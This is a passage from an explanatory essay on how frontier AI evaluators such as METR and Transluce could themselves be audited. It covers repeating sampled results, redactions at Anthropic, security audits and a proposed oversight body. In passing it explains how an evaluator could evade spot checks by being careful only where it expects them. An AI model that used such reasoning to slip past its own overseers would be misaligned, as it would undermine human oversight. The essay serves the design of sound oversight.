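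The employees who talk to evaluators need protection too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

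An outside body with the right to see the messages and the dismissal records could settle the dispute.

### Repeating the work

A results check depends less on anyone's honesty about the relationship. The checker chooses part of an evaluator's work, has another team repeat it, and looks for differences too large to be chance. The repeat readings in Gujarat worked this way. The evaluator should know that its work may be repeated but not which part, or it could be careful only where it expects a check.

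Repeating a random sample of an evaluator's results is a good way to find widespread carelessness but can easily miss a single suppressed result. Suppose an evaluator reports 200 results, 20 of them wrong, and a second team repeats 20 chosen at random. The team has about an 89% chance of repeating at least one wrong result. If only two are wrong, the chance falls to 19%. A developer that pressured an evaluator would probably care about one or two findings that threatened a release, so a checker should always repeat the results on which the release decision depended and choose the rest at random.

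Language models also give different answers to the same question, so two honest teams will rarely get identical figures. Suppose a model completed a dangerous task in 12 of 100 attempts for the original evaluator and 18 of 100 for the second team. A gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence of a mistake. If both teams made 1,000 attempts and got 12% and 18%, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The second team also needs the same version of the model, the same settings and a full record of the method. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures and make them reproducible wherever possible, which would make repeating them much less work.

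Secrecy can make an assessment impossible to repeat. For an assessment published on November 5, 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also said the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. METR disclosed some disagreement and uncertainty within its team.

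Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that a full account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

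There is good reason to withhold the details from the public, but researchers from another organisation could still sign the same confidentiality agreement, work from the same data inside Anthropic and publish only whether they reached the same estimate. McCandlish's agreement with the estimate is weaker confirmation because he works for the company being assessed.

Readers can't infer much about METR's independence from the direction of the finding. It was alarming and gave critics of Anthropic a reason to demand regulation, but it could also have helped the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Some investors would have been pleased to hear that Anthropic's AI was speeding up its research. Readers would learn more from a repeat of the assessment, which would also partly address concerns about the evaluator who was discussing a job with the company.

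### What exists for AI evaluators now

Most structural checking consists of evaluators disclosing facts about their own funding and staff. Until recently, even this disclosure was uncommon. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. It proposed that every report cover six subjects: who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, their access and other resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. AEF-1, published eight months later, calls for some of the same information.

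Outside checks of evaluators do exist in one area, security. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) contains an independent auditor's report on the security controls of the platform METR uses to run evaluations. SOC 2 is a common type of report on how a service provider protects data, and a Type 1 report considers how the controls are designed on a particular date, not how well they work over time. The report would help a developer decide whether to trust METR with secrets, but it does not cover whether METR is independent of the developers it assesses or whether its findings are right. The focus on security is consistent with developers' incentives, since they have a commercial reason to insist on an evaluator's security but much less reason to pay for a check on its willingness to criticise them.

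The only checks on conduct are promises of disclosure, such as Transluce's list of declined requests and METR's right to object publicly to redactions at Anthropic. No outside body appears to inspect how evaluators and developers deal with each other. No programme regularly repeats a sample of evaluators' work. Several organisations sometimes test the same model, but they usually study different risks with different methods, so a disagreement between them rarely shows that one of them made a mistake.

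### A body to audit the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors. It would be a non-profit that writes standards, subject to the government's final approval, and can revoke auditors' accreditation. It would also need to innovate as quickly as private companies do.

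Such a body could perform all three kinds of check by comparing an auditor's disclosures with its accounts, reading the correspondence behind a disputed finding, and sending a second team to repeat part of an audit. It would need a legal right to see confidential material held by both the auditor and the developer. Otherwise, a developer could cite confidentiality to block any inspection that might embarrass it. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary of Commerce some of the same powers, including the power to revoke a verifier's licence.

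Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for research into how many audits take place and how good they are, with the results made public. This needs no legislation and could begin quickly, and insurers in particular would want to know which auditors to believe. But if most of the money came from AI companies, the researchers would depend on the same companies as the auditors they were studying.

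Either scheme would be difficult to staff because the field is small. Bak-Coleman notes that a METR board member was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance and one of Brundage's co-authors. Transluce will report on its conditions at OpenAI using a standard from a group that it founded and chairs. These connections are natural in a new field, and someone has to write the first standard. But if an oversight body drew all its inspectors from this small circle, they would be judging their friends and former colleagues. It could recruit some inspectors from financial auditing, nuclear inspection or aviation, since checking for pressure on an evaluator takes less knowledge of AI than checking a test of a model.

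### Who checks the last checker

An oversight body can also be careless or too close to the companies, so it seems to need its own overseer. If each layer of oversight repeats a tenth of the work of the layer below, and a repeat costs as much as the original, even endless layers would add only about 11% to the cost of the first audits. The problem is finding a checker at each level who does not depend on the people below.

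Mature systems deal with this by ending the chain at a public body that has no clients and making that body answer to several others. After the 737 MAX crashes, for example, an inspector general, a congressional committee and an international panel each examined the FAA. None of them needed the FAA's business, and their reasons to be critical differed. Courts add another check when they can review a regulator's decisions.

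Failures can also expose a bad overseer. If an aircraft crashes or a company collapses after an inspector has approved it, the inspector cannot hide the failure from outsiders. Brundage and colleagues hope that AI auditing standards will improve through lessons from real outcomes. The most serious AI failures may be too rare or too destructive to provide many lessons, so an AI overseer would have to rely more on deliberately repeating checks and on near misses that companies were required to report.

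Frontier AI currently has no body that oversees the evaluators. If METR objects to one of Anthropic's redactions, no one outside the two organisations has the authority to read the passage and settle the dispute.
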